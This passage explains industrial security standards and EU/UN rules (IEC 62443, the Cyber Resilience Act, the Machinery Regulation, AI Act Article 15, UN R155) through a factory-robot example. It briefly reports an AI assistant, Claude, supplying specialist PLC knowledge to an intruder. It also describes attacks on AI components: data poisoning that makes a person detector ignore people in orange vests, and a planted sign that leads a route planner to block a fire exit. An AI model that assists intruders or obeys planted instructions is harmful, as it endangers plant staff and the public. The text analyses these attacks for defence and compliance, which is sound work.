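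Separating systems has long served both security and physical operation. Engineers divided plant networks to stop faults from spreading well before they worried much about intruders. Stouffer and colleagues warn that combining control and safety functions in one system can give a sophisticated attacker access to both at once. The failure of a shared power supply or a fault in shared software could also disable both.

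Change control may be the most useful overlap. In the process CISA's guide describes, engineers, safety specialists, operators and maintenance staff review a proposed change before a manager approves it. Staff back up the system immediately before and after making the change. The review can catch a setting that would overfill the tank, and the backups help staff recover from a bad patch or an attack. This process is slow, so the guide asks for a faster route when attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

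### How standards set priorities

IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for industrial security, divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between them. The owner assesses the risk to each zone and sets a target security level based on the kind of attacker the zone should withstand. The series does not rank confidentiality, integrity and availability for the whole plant.

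| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaks a rule casually or by accident |
| 2 | Someone who acts on purpose with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Someone with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | Someone with sophisticated means, extensive resources, the same specialist knowledge and strong motivation |

A zone can have a different level for each of seven requirements: authentication, control over what users may do, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability of resources. The tank's PLC might need level 3 for integrity and availability but only level 1 for confidentiality, while the archive of engineering drawings might need level 3 for confidentiality and level 1 for availability. Setting levels this way is close to ranking by hazard and function.

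The levels are based on the assumption that specialist knowledge is scarce, which AI is making less true. Claude supplied some of that knowledge to the intruder in Monterrey. An owner who chose level 2 because few local criminals understood PLCs may need to reconsider.

The series also contains a rule for conflicts. Its part on system requirements, IEC 62443-3-3, says security measures must not harm the essential functions of a system that needs high availability, unless a risk assessment supports the exception. Essential functions are those that maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. Several consequences match the conflicts above:

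- A system must not lock out accounts that staff need for essential functions, even temporarily.
- The failure of the service that issues certificates must not interrupt essential functions.
- Essential functions must continue when the barrier around a zone closes and cuts it off.

The operator's screen at the tank could therefore keep its password but not its ten-minute lockout. The rule does not cover conflicts between two essential functions, such as keeping the street dry and keeping the town supplied, so the owner has to settle those in the hazard analysis.

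Under zero trust, no user or device is trusted merely because it is inside the network. The system repeatedly checks identity and circumstances, and is designed as if an intruder had already got in. Applied strictly, this could make a pump wait for a distant identity server before responding to an operator. CISA and its co-authors therefore reject copying zero trust wholesale from IT to physical systems as "neither reasonable nor feasible", and put safety and continued operation first when judging risk.

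Under the guide, many of the checks happen away from the old controllers. Remote users pass through a single hardened computer, called a jump host, which can require a second proof of identity and record the session even if the PLC behind it supports neither. When a measure would disrupt the process, the owner documents an exception and adds another protection. Like IEC 62443, the guide emphasises network zones, and CISA (2026) named zones and conduits as a focus when it launched the guide. The guide is advice, written mainly for US government organisations, so its influence elsewhere will depend on what buyers ask of their suppliers.

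### What EU and UN rules require

European law makes some of these measures compulsory, mostly for manufacturers. The dates below are those in force in December 2026.

| Rule | Main security duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Carmakers manage cyber risks over a vehicle's whole life | In the EU, to new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with digital elements design them securely, fix flaws and report attacks | Reporting since 11 September 2026; the main duties from 11 December 2027 |
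| Machinery Regulation | Corrupted software, data or connections must not make a machine dangerous | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems are accurate, robust and secure | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. Manufacturers must assess a product's risks, protect its data and commands from unauthorised changes, and supply security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

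The Act requires makers to provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, so a plant has less to retest. It generally favours automatic updates, but its introductory text exempts industrial settings where they could interfere with operations.

The Machinery Regulation treats tampering as a safety problem. Its clause on protection against corruption requires that connecting another device to a machine not create a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them from accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software, whether legitimate or not. This evidence can help distinguish tampering from a hardware fault, such as a worn-out memory chip, that alters the same data. A related clause requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable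 malicious attempts that could lead to a hazardous situation.

The Regulation also affects privacy. It requires some machines to keep records of safety-related decisions for a year, but only to show that the machine meets the rules. An employer could not cite this requirement to justify using those records to time workers' breaks.

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to covering the attacks on AI components. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to change their behaviour, including, where appropriate, attempts that use poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models or inputs designed to cause mistakes. It also suggests backup or fail-safe plans for faults.

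The AI Act's deadlines changed in 2026. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a June press release, presents the amendment as a way to support companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, identifies it as Regulation 2026/1744 and gives the new dates for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels mainly gained time for itself. The delay gives makers of physical machines longer to sell learned safety functions without meeting Article 15.

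UN Regulation 155 regulates the carmaker's organisation as well as the car. Before a vehicle type can go on sale, the maker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its system of managing cyber risks. Under that system, the maker must manage risks from suppliers, monitor for new attacks after the sale and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Many carmakers use the ISO/SAE 21434 method to produce the evidence. The regulation's list of threats includes tampering with what a sensor measures, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. An attack that uses a sticker on a road sign is harder to classify under both the regulation and ISO/SAE 21434.

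### One factory robot under several laws

Suppose a company sells a mobile robot that carries parts around factories. An AI planner reads signs and chooses routes. A separate AI model detects people and slows the robot near them, and a conventional laser scanner stops it if anything comes too close. The robot is not a road vehicle, so UN Regulation 155 does not apply. A delivery van with the same planner would be subject to that regulation and exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act.

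| Event | Cyber Resilience Act | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, Article 15, where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder raises the robot's speed limit through its Wi-Fi | The maker must protect settings from unauthorised changes | The same duty, because the change could injure someone; the robot must also keep evidence | The person detector must resist attempts to alter its performance |
| Attackers exploit a flaw in the Wi-Fi software | The maker reports it within 24 hours and supplies a fix | Applies if the flaw could make the robot dangerous | Applies if the flaw affects the detector |
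| Poisoned training data makes the detector ignore people in orange vests | Covers the security of the maker's development only in general terms | The detector performs a safety function, so the maker must address the hazard | The maker needs measures against data poisoning |
| A planted sign tells the planner to park across a fire exit | Probably no breach, since nobody has altered any data | Uncertain, since the robot is standing still | Probably outside, if the planner has no safety function |

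The three laws overlap most on the changed speed limit. One protection, such as a signed setting that the robot checks before moving, could help meet all three, and the maker could reuse much of the same evidence for each. The Cyber Resilience Act lets makers of high-risk AI products use compliance with it to show that they meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. For machines, the maker also has to check whether the amended AI Act applies Article 15 directly or leaves the requirement to the Machinery Regulation.

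The rules do not clearly cover the robot blocking the fire exit. It is in what its maker considers a safe state, stopped with its scanner working, and the planner followed a sign that anyone could have put up. A regulator could argue that the planner has a safety function because its mistakes can endanger people. The maker could reply that the laser scanner is there to prevent injuries. Responsibility would then fall largely on the factory, which must keep its exits clear under fire safety rules but may know little about how the planner interprets signs. A fixed map of places where the robot may never stop would solve most of the problem, and the factory could demand one in its contract.

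The rules also start to apply at different times. A robot that reaches the EU market in March 2027 has to meet the Machinery Regulation. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin nine months later, and Article 15 of the AI Act could apply to AI in such products only from August 2028. If the robot stays in use for 15 years without a substantial modification, it may never have to meet the design requirements of either later law, although its maker will still have to report attacks on it. A buyer in early 2027 would therefore do well to ask for the later requirements in the contract, along with a stated period of security updates.
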